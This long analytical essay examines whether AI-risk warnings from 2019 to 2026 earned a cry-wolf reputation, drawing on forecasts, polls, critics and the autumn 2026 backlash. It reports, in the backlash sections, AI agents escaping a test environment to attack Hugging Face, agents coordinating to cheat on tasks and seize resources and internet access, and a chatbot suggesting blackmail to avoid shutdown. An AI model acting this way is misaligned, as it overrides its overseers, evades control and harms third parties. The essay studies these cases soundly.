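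Where the response did fall short, the main problem was lack of time rather than distrust. By 22 May, maintainers had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. It was still early in the usual 90-day period for repairs, but several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. This is closer to alert fatigue, except that the maintainers wanted to respond. Many had also had to deal with worthless AI-written reports. The Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman said the early ones had been "kind of funny", but despite those false alarms he noticed when the reports suddenly became good.

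An experiment could directly measure how the GPT-2 episode affects responses to later warnings. Researchers could randomly assign security managers to read the popular account of GPT-2, an accurate account that includes OpenAI's doubts, or an unrelated text, and then show them all the Mythos announcement. They could compare how much each group trusted the warning and how quickly its members installed the next urgent security fixes. If the popular account lowered the response and the accurate one didn't, the damage would come from how people retell the episode rather than from OpenAI's decision. Giving half of each group the same warning from the AI Security Institute instead would show whether people had lost trust in AI companies or in warnings about AI generally.

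Any surveys from before April 2026 that asked people whether they remembered GPT-2 could also help. Asking now is less useful, because people who already distrusted Anthropic are more likely to have come across the comparison.

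## The extinction warnings of 2023 and their record since

In 2023, AI researchers and executives warned of human extinction from machines that did not yet exist, whereas Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview concerned an existing model. Critics often treat the 2023 warnings as failed predictions anyway, though most of the people who gave them predicted very little.

### What the warners said

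The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) appeared on 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories of this open letter, who now number 31,810, asked all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and said governments should make them stop if they refused. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute was not asking anyone to stop all AI research or withdraw existing products. The major labs carried on. The letter asked whether people should develop minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but it didn't say when this might happen or how likely it was. The six months was the time for labs and outside experts to write shared safety rules, not a prediction of when disaster would happen.

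On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement signed by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). It called for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Statement on AI Risk* explains that the centre kept the statement short to open up discussion and to show how many experts took the danger seriously. The statement contains no date, probability or particular policy.

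Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about superhuman AI for two decades, thought a six-month pause was far too little. He wrote in TIME that March that if people went ahead with building superhuman AI, "everyone will die". He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and governments that were willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. He gave no date for the disaster. His prediction is conditional, as Peter de Jager's was about the year 2000, but he was nearly certain of it. It would clearly be wrong if someone built superhuman AI by anything like today's methods and people survived.

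Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. He had once thought machines might need up to 50 years to outsmart people, but he now tentatively estimated 5 to 20, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. When an interviewer asked about the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he said only that it was "not inconceivable". He hadn't signed the pause letter because he expected other countries, such as China, to continue.

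| | Dated prediction | Probability of disaster | Policy request |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause letter** | None | None | Six-month pause in training the largest models |
| **Extinction statement** | None | None | Nothing specific |
| **Yudkowsky in TIME** | None | Near certainty, if people build superhuman AI | Indefinite worldwide halt, by force if necessary |
| **Hinton** | AI smarter than people between 2028 and 2043 | "Not inconceivable" | A big research effort |

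Hinton's range is the only forecast in the table with a date, and it is for a level of intelligence rather than a catastrophe. He softened it in a lecture in early 2024, where, according to Analytics India Magazine, he gave a 50% probability that AI would become smarter than people within 20 years. He has also put the chance of AI taking control at 10% to 20%, which he called "just a wild guess" (PPC Land).

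Under the cost-loss rule, asking for a pause still implies a judgment that the harm it might prevent outweighs its drawbacks. Critics can reasonably dispute that judgment, but the fact that nothing terrible happened in the following six months is hardly evidence either way.

### "Too successful too soon"

Some who shared the concern worried early on about how the warnings would look later. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, suggested in 2023 that the campaign had perhaps been "too successful too soon". He thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps more than 20 or 30, but his colleagues outside the field were getting the impression it was close.

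He imagined a 2028 in which AI had brought many benefits and some harms, but nothing near a catastrophe, and the alarm of 2023 looked a bit silly, "like Limits to Growth all over again". Politicians who had spoken up were embarrassed. The real danger was only then becoming acute, so advocates lost their audience just when they most needed it. He advised them to say openly that the danger might be more than a decade away, and to work with researchers studying AI's present harms, who were likely to look right in five years.

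One reader replied that few people would accuse the advocates of 2023 of crying wolf even if transformative AI was 20 or 30 years off, because AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033 and people would expect more to come. Ó hÉigeartaigh considered this a strong counter-argument. Another thought impressive products would have the opposite effect, because people would enjoy them, see little harm and conclude that "doomers" had held back something wonderful. A third had the casual impression that campaigners against nuclear war had kept the public's attention for decades without a nuclear war.

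Progress so far has been fast enough to favour the first reader, but the second reader's argument doesn't depend on slow progress. An extremely capable AI that is mostly harmless could make the warnings look more foolish than a disappointing AI would.

The warnings lost ground quickly. OODA Loop carried a report on how Silicon Valley had stifled the "AI doom" movement in 2024. Expired forecasts can't have been the main reason, because even the earliest date in Hinton's range was four years away. The advocates still had many supporters. A 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence has 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter. But signing is easy, and people who had stopped believing the warnings would not have signed. Public and political hostility had also grown by the autumn of 2026.

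### A search for failed predictions

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, said in December 2024 that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem. He was moderating the panel recorded in DealBook Summit's *The A.I. Revolution* (2024). He thought people were starting to discount the advocates' predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". Sarah Guo, a venture capitalist on the panel, said people had once thought the same about everything from trains to electricity.

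Testing Roose's claim about a loss of trust and its cause would take surveys that followed the same people as new models came out. Nobody seems to have run any. The following month, a sympathetic writer took up an easier question in an essay, whether the advocates had made any false predictions to begin with.

The writer started with Guo's examples, trains and electricity, and found nobody credible who had expected either to end the world. Victorian doctors speculated that the jolting of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after one killed a telegraph lineman. When a man in Hawaii sued in 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider, fearing that it would create a black hole, physicists explained why it was safe. By contrast, some of the most cited AI experts are themselves warning of extinction.

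For the charge against AI safety advocates, the writer collected five published accusations of crying wolf and found that none cited a specific prediction that had failed. Some treated calls for regulation as though they were forecasts. The writer then asked Twitter users for examples. No reply contained a specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false, but two came fairly close:

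- The Future Society, a policy group, proposed strict rules in 2023 for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations, on the grounds that they could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Developers would have to withdraw any model they could not show to be "absolutely trustworthy". Meta had already released a model above the lower limit for anyone to download.
- StopAI, a civil resistance group, had reportedly claimed that every model above 10²³ operations risked causing extinction and demanded their deletion, then removed this from its website. The writer could not confirm the story but didn't find it surprising.

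OpenAI's GPT-3 passed that threshold in 2020, so if StopAI did say this, it was warning about models that people had already used for years without disaster. The Future Society's limit was a poor choice for a similar reason, although it was not a forecast.

The search was not very thorough, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and the writer's followers mostly leaned the same way. The definition also helped the advocates, because most of them avoid dates, and a search for expired predictions would find few from them however bad their judgment was. The writer admits that Yudkowsky's refusal to give dates can look like honesty or evasion. Keeping score of predictions rewards people who stay vague, as defenders of frequent warning have to concede.

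It also left out exaggerated claims about the present. In the comments, a researcher complained that a popular account called AI Safety Memes had presented an experiment as if an AI had tried to escape in the wild. Another reader compared the posts and thought the account had quoted the researcher almost word for word.

To the writer's credit, the essay includes a test that the advocates it supports could fail. The writer thinks it will be fair to say they cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years at most.

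### Forecasts that missed or moved

Failed forecasts by people who signed the 2023 warnings are not hard to find, but the clear failures are about what AI would be able to do or whose work it would take over, not about catastrophe. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve of the most prominent public predictions. It had settled five by August 2026, and only one of those had come true, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

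Three signatories of the 2023 warnings made predictions about 2025 that did not come true. Elon Musk, who signed the pause letter, expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who signed the extinction statement, said AI would be writing 90% of code by then. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who also signed the statement, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025. All three run AI companies and have commercial reasons to predict fast progress, so their failed predictions may reflect salesmanship more than the judgment of safety advocates.

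The fourth miss was Hinton's 2016 statement that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Bolt (2026) used this against "AI doomerism" in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, published in the conservative outlet Townhall. The criticism of Hinton's timing is fair, much as it was fair to criticize Paul Ehrlich's after he lost his bet on metals. Hinton was also wrong about how easily a machine that does part of a job can replace the person doing it. But his mistake is little help in deciding whether people could control something much cleverer than themselves.

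Other forecasts have been pushed back without quite failing. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* reports that in early 2025 Amodei thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. One critic pointed out that in 2023 he had described something similar as two or three years away, and compared him with Musk, who has promised self-driving cars "next year" for a decade. But Amodei's predicted date moved back only about a year between 2023 and early 2025, so it was still getting closer.

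The best-known scenario that puts a date on an AI catastrophe is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI progresses from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027, and in one ending it wipes out humanity. The scenario follows the course of events they thought was the single most likely, which was faster than their median estimate.

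Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the first year of their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's speed, and raised that estimate to about 75% in July. They had predicted a score of 85% on a standard programming test by mid-2025, and the best model got 74.5%. But OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had expected. They also acknowledged that a graph they had shared contained an error.

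At 65% of the original speed, the leap to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. Slower growth in computing power and research staff would delay it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's middle estimate for the full automation of programming was 2029, and Eli Lifland's was the early 2030s.

*AI 2027* handled its forecast well, because it predicted things that anyone could measure and its authors published the results when they were behind. That may not protect them from ridicule, since the title will be easy to mock in January 2028 and few of the people mocking it will have read the revised dates.

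Several other claims can be checked at about the same time. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said in 2025 that "we're two years away from something we could lose control over". *Consider chilling out in 2028*, written the same year for an audience worried about AI, proposed that readers seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 "feels basically like it does today", but acknowledged having no precise definition of that condition. Ó hÉigeartaigh had also imagined a 2028 in which the warnings looked silly.

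Advocates can avoid this problem by not basing their requests on short timelines. The philosopher Toby Ord told Wiblin that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, could easily be more than a decade away. He still wants a moratorium on superintelligence because he thinks much faster progress is possible. An uneventful 2028 would weaken that argument only slightly.

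### Forecasts that were too cautious

A broader comparison suggests that most forecasters underestimated AI progress, although the Ledger's misses give the impression that AI has disappointed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The forecasts came from superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events), AI researchers, company leaders, the public and Todd himself.

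| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics** | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| **LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test** | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| **Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic** | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
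| **AI solves a major open problem in mathematics** | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. That fits the Ledger's results, since it collects prominent predictions and many of the most prominent come from company leaders.

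Even Hinton's predictions may now be too cautious. Fortune (2026) reported in June that he predicted AI would surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade. Three months later, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics.

Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he has an interest in the result, and he chose which forecasts to include. But he reports his own errors, including giving only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. "Almost everyone" is a little too strong, because Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a survey in which forecasters expected a score of 88% on the programming test by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%. The same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

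Prominent sceptics have poor records too. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked the claims of Zitron, a widely cited critic of the industry. Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, but the company's revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026.

Another critic, Gary Marcus, makes a different version of the crying-wolf charge. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that people who insisted AGI was close made governments covet unreliable technology and drew attention away from present harms. He fears that nobody will listen when real AGI arrives. He could still be right that AGI is far off, since test scores are not AGI. But Todd's comparison makes it harder to argue that the advocates exaggerated the speed of progress. Marcus himself had dismissed a 2025 forecast of the recent advances in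 mathematics as "pure fantasy".

### Why faster progress doesn't confirm the danger

A warning of extinction combines at least two claims, that AI will become much more capable than people and that people will then fail to control it. Todd's results are about the first. Suppose that in 2023 someone gave a 50% chance of smarter-than-human AI by 2040 and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it came, for an overall risk of 10%. If fast progress raises the first figure to 90%, the overall risk rises to 18%. That is a good reason to worry more, but the 20% estimate is still the same guess as in 2023.

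Progress without disaster might even lower confidence in the warnings, so Roose has a point here. Suppose one person thinks every major advance carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, another thinks 1%, and a listener finds them equally believable. After five advances without catastrophe, the listener's confidence in the first person should fall from 50% to about 38%. But just as tolerating low doses of a drug is only weak evidence that a higher dose is safe, surviving the earlier advances is only weak evidence about the later one that most advocates fear, after which AI could resist correction.

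The same forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities were mostly right that it would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. So a jump in ability does not reliably change the world by as much, at least not immediately. Companies take time to reorganise their work around a new tool. An AI that escaped control might not have to wait for companies to reorganise, so the delay is only modest reassurance about extinction.

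Better evidence on the second claim would come from how AI systems behave, such as whether they follow instructions when they detect no monitoring, and whether people can still correct them as they become more capable. Someone could predict every test score correctly without having any particular insight into either question. According to PPC Land, Hinton thinks most experts would put the chance of AI taking control, if it becomes much smarter than people, between 1% and 99%.

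## The backlash of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old AI researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He wrote that he had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had 169 million views a week later, according to *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026). By then, President Donald Trump had called the fear of AI a hoax, and critics on the left and the right were accusing people who warned about AI of exaggerating or trying to make money.

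### What Coxon and Hubinger said

In his most quoted claim, Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely thought their technology might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and he denied that this was a marketing stunt. Less than 90 minutes later, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces both posts, along with similar ones from current and former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

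The next day Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper that he was less afraid of today's models than of AI that could "make itself more intelligent". Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Coxon wanted AI companies to coordinate and thought safety decisions should not be made only inside them, according to *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade* (Kanchwala, 2026). He also suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable (Geudens, 2026, *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’*).

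Coxon's claim can be checked now, and it seems to be true of many people at these companies, though those who agreed with him had more reason to reply. Hubinger's claim is a forecast that runs until September 2036. If humanity survives until then, that will be only slight evidence against his forecast, much as a winter without a pandemic was only slight evidence against the flu experts of 1976 who had privately given similar odds.

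Company leaders soon joined in. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. He cited AI's growing ability to build its own successors and a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks.

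Amodei's warning is more open to a later charge of crying wolf than Hubinger's 10% estimate, because its twelve-month window ends in September 2027. It will also be hard to judge. He wrote that a swarm "could be capable" of this, and he warned of the resulting damage only if nobody put safeguards in place, so a year without such damage would be little evidence either way.

### Old alarms and bad forecasters

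Some critics compared the new warnings to older ones. The title of Queen (2026), *AI Is Going to Destroy Us All*, continues "Just Like Everything Else Was Supposed To". Strom (2026), in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID*, a column for the conservative site HotAir, called the AI panic all three "rolled up into one package".

This argument deserves some weight because most people can't judge claims about superintelligence themselves. They can reasonably ask how earlier alarms turned out, and start out doubtful if most came to little. But Strom's examples are poor. Engineers who set computers' clocks forward before 2000 found real faults, and Covid killed millions of people. Strom's complaint about Covid is really that frightened people accept measures they would normally refuse. That can happen whether or not the danger is real, so it is a reason to look closely at the proposed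 measures, not to disbelieve the warning.

*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, makes the accusation from the opposite political direction. Jones recalls that Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, and that Elon Musk promised fifteen years ago to put a man on Mars within ten years. These examples are good evidence that technology executives exaggerate, but they were promises about products rather than warnings. Jones also writes that years ago the industry called "unimaginable risks" imminent, but the linked source, the extinction statement of 2023, gave no date.

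Jones thinks AI could do grave damage by helping to build bioweapons or attacking critical infrastructure. Jones fears that, because of constant alarm, when such a catastrophe arrives people will wonder whether a company is about to sell shares. That would be a true cry-wolf effect, but Jones gives no evidence that people have started to respond this way.

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) questions whether working in AI makes someone a good judge of its dangers. He argues that people in the industry are less reliable commentators than outsiders and that most of their predictions have been wrong. One of his examples is an optimistic forecast by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, which astonishes people who develop drugs. Someone who knows a lot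 about training models doesn't necessarily know how diseases, armies or governments behave. People who think AI is extremely powerful are also more likely to take a job building it.

Ball's claim is too harsh about AI's abilities, since company leaders have recently forecast progress better than superforecasters and the public have. It is more defensible about AI's consequences, which nobody has a track record of forecasting.

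### Marketing, cartels and conspiracies

More critics attacked the warners' motives than their predictions, though they disagreed about what the motives were.

Jones calls the warnings "criti-hype", meaning that a company advertises the power of its technology by criticising it. In *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, Tenbarge (2026), another critic of the industry, described a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Strom thinks the companies want regulation that would turn them into a cartel and save them from financial ruin. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI (Basu, 2026, in *I am the Hoax Buster*).

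Strom went furthest, writing that a lot of circumstantial evidence suggested someone had planned the panic and staged the incidents behind it, but that there was "no direct proof". Part of his evidence is that the Wall Street Journal had a story ready before Coxon posted and that Democrats had already written bills. Both have ordinary explanations. People who resign in protest often speak to a newspaper first, and politicians had been hearing about the risk of extinction from AI since at least 2023.

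In the main reply, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) points out that experts with nothing to sell are worried too. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. He also shows that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Several people have given up a lot of money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, risked $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

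This is convincing evidence that the people giving the warnings believe what they say. The survey is a little less impressive than it sounds, since worried researchers may have been more willing to answer and the question covered outcomes short of extinction. The Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that most experts see no scientific support for claims of *imminent* danger to the whole species. That is compatible with the survey, because a researcher can think a disaster fairly likely in the long run without expecting it this decade.

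A company can sincerely fear its product and still benefit from rules that hurt its smaller rivals, so sincerity doesn't answer the charge about regulation. The critics contradict one another about what regulation would do. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", whereas Strom thinks regulation would rescue them. Which of them is right depends on the rule. An expensive licence would favour companies that can afford lawyers. Coxon's temporary ban on improving models would hurt the leading companies most, which is a reason to doubt that Coxon is acting for them. Share prices slipped on 14 September as investors considered the prospect of a slower AI build-out.

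Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, makes a version of the charge that doesn't depend on a conspiracy. He accepts that many people at these companies mean what they say, but argues that ten years of such talk has made the companies richer and more powerful. There is some historical support for this. Donors worried about AI funded grants and fellowships for years, and some of the people they trained went to work in AI laboratories. Two of the movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Kokotajlo himself told The Inquirer that many advocates risked being "too cozy with AI companies". But Marcus's claim that investors put in billions more after every warning is harder to accept, because the companies' fast-growing revenue also attracted them.

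He and Ball say that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing, such as fraud and deepfakes. Experiments have not found that it distracts ordinary readers, but they can't show whether it takes up time that a parliament would otherwise give to those harms.

Some attacks were personal. The political scientist Ian Bremmer said he was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Marcus, who disagrees with Coxon about extinction, defended him, pointing out that Coxon had worked at OpenAI for over two years before joining Anthropic and that people were calling him a Democratic operative without real evidence.

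### Where the 10% came from

The best objections were about evidence. Ball complained that nobody had asked Hubinger how he arrived at his number, which seemed "plucked out of thin air". Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, explains that this matters because most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will assume it is an expert estimate, like a weather forecaster's chance of rain. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one.

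Gold is right that the number isn't a measurement, and Hubinger would have done better to call it a guess, as Hinton has called his own. But dropping the number might make things worse. Americans who heard only of a "very real possibility" in 1976 could not tell how worried the flu experts were. People who say the risk is close to zero don't have a track record either.

Marcus writes that even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how that would lead to every human's death, and that he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. When CNN asked Coxon for a scenario, Coxon pointed to the OpenAI agents' hacking, which Ball thought was a very thin answer.

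Eliezer Yudkowsky has long replied to this objection that you can be sure of losing to a much better chess player without knowing which moves will beat you. The analogy works if AI will be that much better than people and will be working against them. It works less well for extinction, because killing everyone is much harder than winning. Marcus also expects superintelligence eventually, but not soon, so he and Coxon disagree partly about timing.

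The table sorts the attacks.

| | Cites failed predictions | Alleges bad motives | Disputes the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Queen** | Earlier panics | | |
| **Strom** | Y2K, climate change, Covid | A cartel and a planned panic | The agents did what they were told |
| **Trump** | Other supposed hoaxes | A "SICK conspiracy" | |
| **Sacks** | | A "psyop" | |
| **Tenbarge** | | Profit from panic | |
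| **Jones** | Spam, Mars, lost jobs | Self-promotion | No evidence that AI can improve itself |
| **Ball** | The industry's poor record | Accepts that they are sincere | The 10% has no basis |
| **Gold** | | | Nobody is an expert on this |
| **Marcus** | | Accepts that many are sincere | No believable route to extinction |

None of these critics named a predicted AI catastrophe whose date had passed. If false alarms had damaged the warners' credibility, their opponents would probably have quoted them. The critics mostly relied instead on suspicion of rich technology companies, which people would probably have felt without any earlier warning.

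### Two readings of the same incidents

The argument came just after several disclosures about AI agents misbehaving. The best known was the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the agents responsible in a supposedly sealed environment. It disclosed the attack in late July, and an outside investigation in August suggested the incident was much worse than OpenAI's first account implied.

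Advocates considered this the kind of behaviour they had warned about. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name, describes swarms of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access. Sceptics blamed OpenAI. Ball quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that the company had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking and had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. The operators could have shut the agents down at any time if they had been paying attention. Strom thought the agents had done what they were told inside a defective test environment.

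These accounts are more compatible than either side suggested. Poor security explains how the agents got out but not what they did afterwards. Mitchell's point that people could have stopped the agents is reassuring about the agents' abilities, but much less so about human oversight, because those people weren't watching. The incidents are decent evidence that companies can lose track of their systems for a while, which is relevant to whether people will be able to control more capable ones. They are weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because the agents could not have resisted a determined attempt to switch them off.

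Strom's views show that the two sides sometimes differed little. In a second column on the same day, *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, Strom (2026) wrote that AI hacking was a serious danger and that an enemy country with a good model was reason enough to worry.

### Money and organisation on both sides

Opponents of AI safety advocates had organised well before September. By April 2026 Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump were backing super PACs, American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums. These groups called the advocates "doomers" who were holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Sacks had started his own group. After someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among those who blamed the advocates' rhetoric. An account in the alleged attacker's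 name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

Some of the pressure was legal. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit brought by Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, which had supported an AI safety law in California. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics, while some of the groups said it was trying to intimidate them. Responding to a subpoena can take a lot of a small group's time and money, even if the public trusts the group completely.

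The advocates had money too, and spent some of it on online creators. The videos on the British group ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, but one video it paid a creator to make got 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 such projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. A fellowship in Berkeley supported experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their output dealt with AI's effects on society.

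Sacks is right that there was an organised and well-funded campaign, but it was not secret, since its leaders described it to a newspaper five months before Coxon resigned. The videos may be a greater risk to the advocates' credibility. Drew Spartz, who makes some of the most popular ones, told creators about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. A viewer who later learns that this was a test, and that nobody was in danger, may trust the next video less.

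### Whether the public stopped listening

Polls don't show a general fall in concern about AI ending humanity, even after three years of new models without a catastrophe. The share of American liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

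Polls taken after Coxon's resignation found widespread concern:

- About two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026)).
- 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down (Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).
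- Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)).

Worry was also growing in Britain, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

This is hard to reconcile with a large cry-wolf effect, but a smaller one is possible. The July incidents and the spread of AI at work gave people new reasons to worry, which could have hidden a loss of trust in the people warning about AI. Conservatives' concern might have risen as liberals' did if they had not heard "doomers" mocked so often. The comparison covers only two dates, so it can't show when the groups moved apart. The party gap was wide by 18–21 September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious (YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)).

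The polls also measure belief in the danger rather than trust in the people warning of it. The closest measure of trust is Quinnipiac's finding that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some of those leaders were themselves giving warnings, so many people must have shared their fear while distrusting them. Holding both views is reasonable, because someone who thinks a company is reckless has more reason to fear what it is building.

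The warnings also did not change public opinion much. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

### Trump's changing position

Trump at first denied the danger entirely. In a series of posts on 14 September he called the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax, compared it with climate change, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, during a live interview and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over". Yet in the same posts he said his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which implies that AI can be dangerous. Euronews' *Enter the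 hoax buster* (2026) reported that governments in Europe and China were more worried.

Less than three weeks later, Trump had changed his approach, though perhaps not his views. On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But on 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management while his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

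A task force costs little and commits Trump to nothing, so this is much less than the advocates wanted, but it is more than one would expect from a government that had stopped listening to them. His reasons are unclear. The agents' attacks may have worried his security officials, and with midterm elections in November, he had good reason to take into account that 91% of Americans considered guardrails for AI important.

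## Whether reducing AI risk would make the risk look imaginary

If advocates persuaded companies and governments to make AI safer, and nothing terrible happened, many people might decide that it had never been dangerous. This is the preparedness paradox applied to AI, and the argument goes like this:

1. Developers adopt safeguards, and the safeguards work.
2. No catastrophe follows.
3. Nobody can observe a world in which developers went without safeguards.
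4. People conclude that the advocates invented the danger.
5. Developers or governments drop the safeguards, and the danger returns.

In a personal blog post, *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K*, Bryan (2026) warned that AI safety was "walking into the same trap" as the engineers who repaired the world's computers before 2000. AI safety advocates have made the point more briefly in online discussions, usually to explain why people who give warnings can get a reputation for crying wolf even when others listen to them.

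When prevention succeeds, people see no disaster. It's less certain that they would then call the danger imaginary and drop the safeguards. Most Americans came to think the year 2000 problem was exaggerated, but by then the repairs were finished and there was nothing left to drop. AI safeguards cost money every day, and some make products slower or less useful, so people would be more tempted to drop them.

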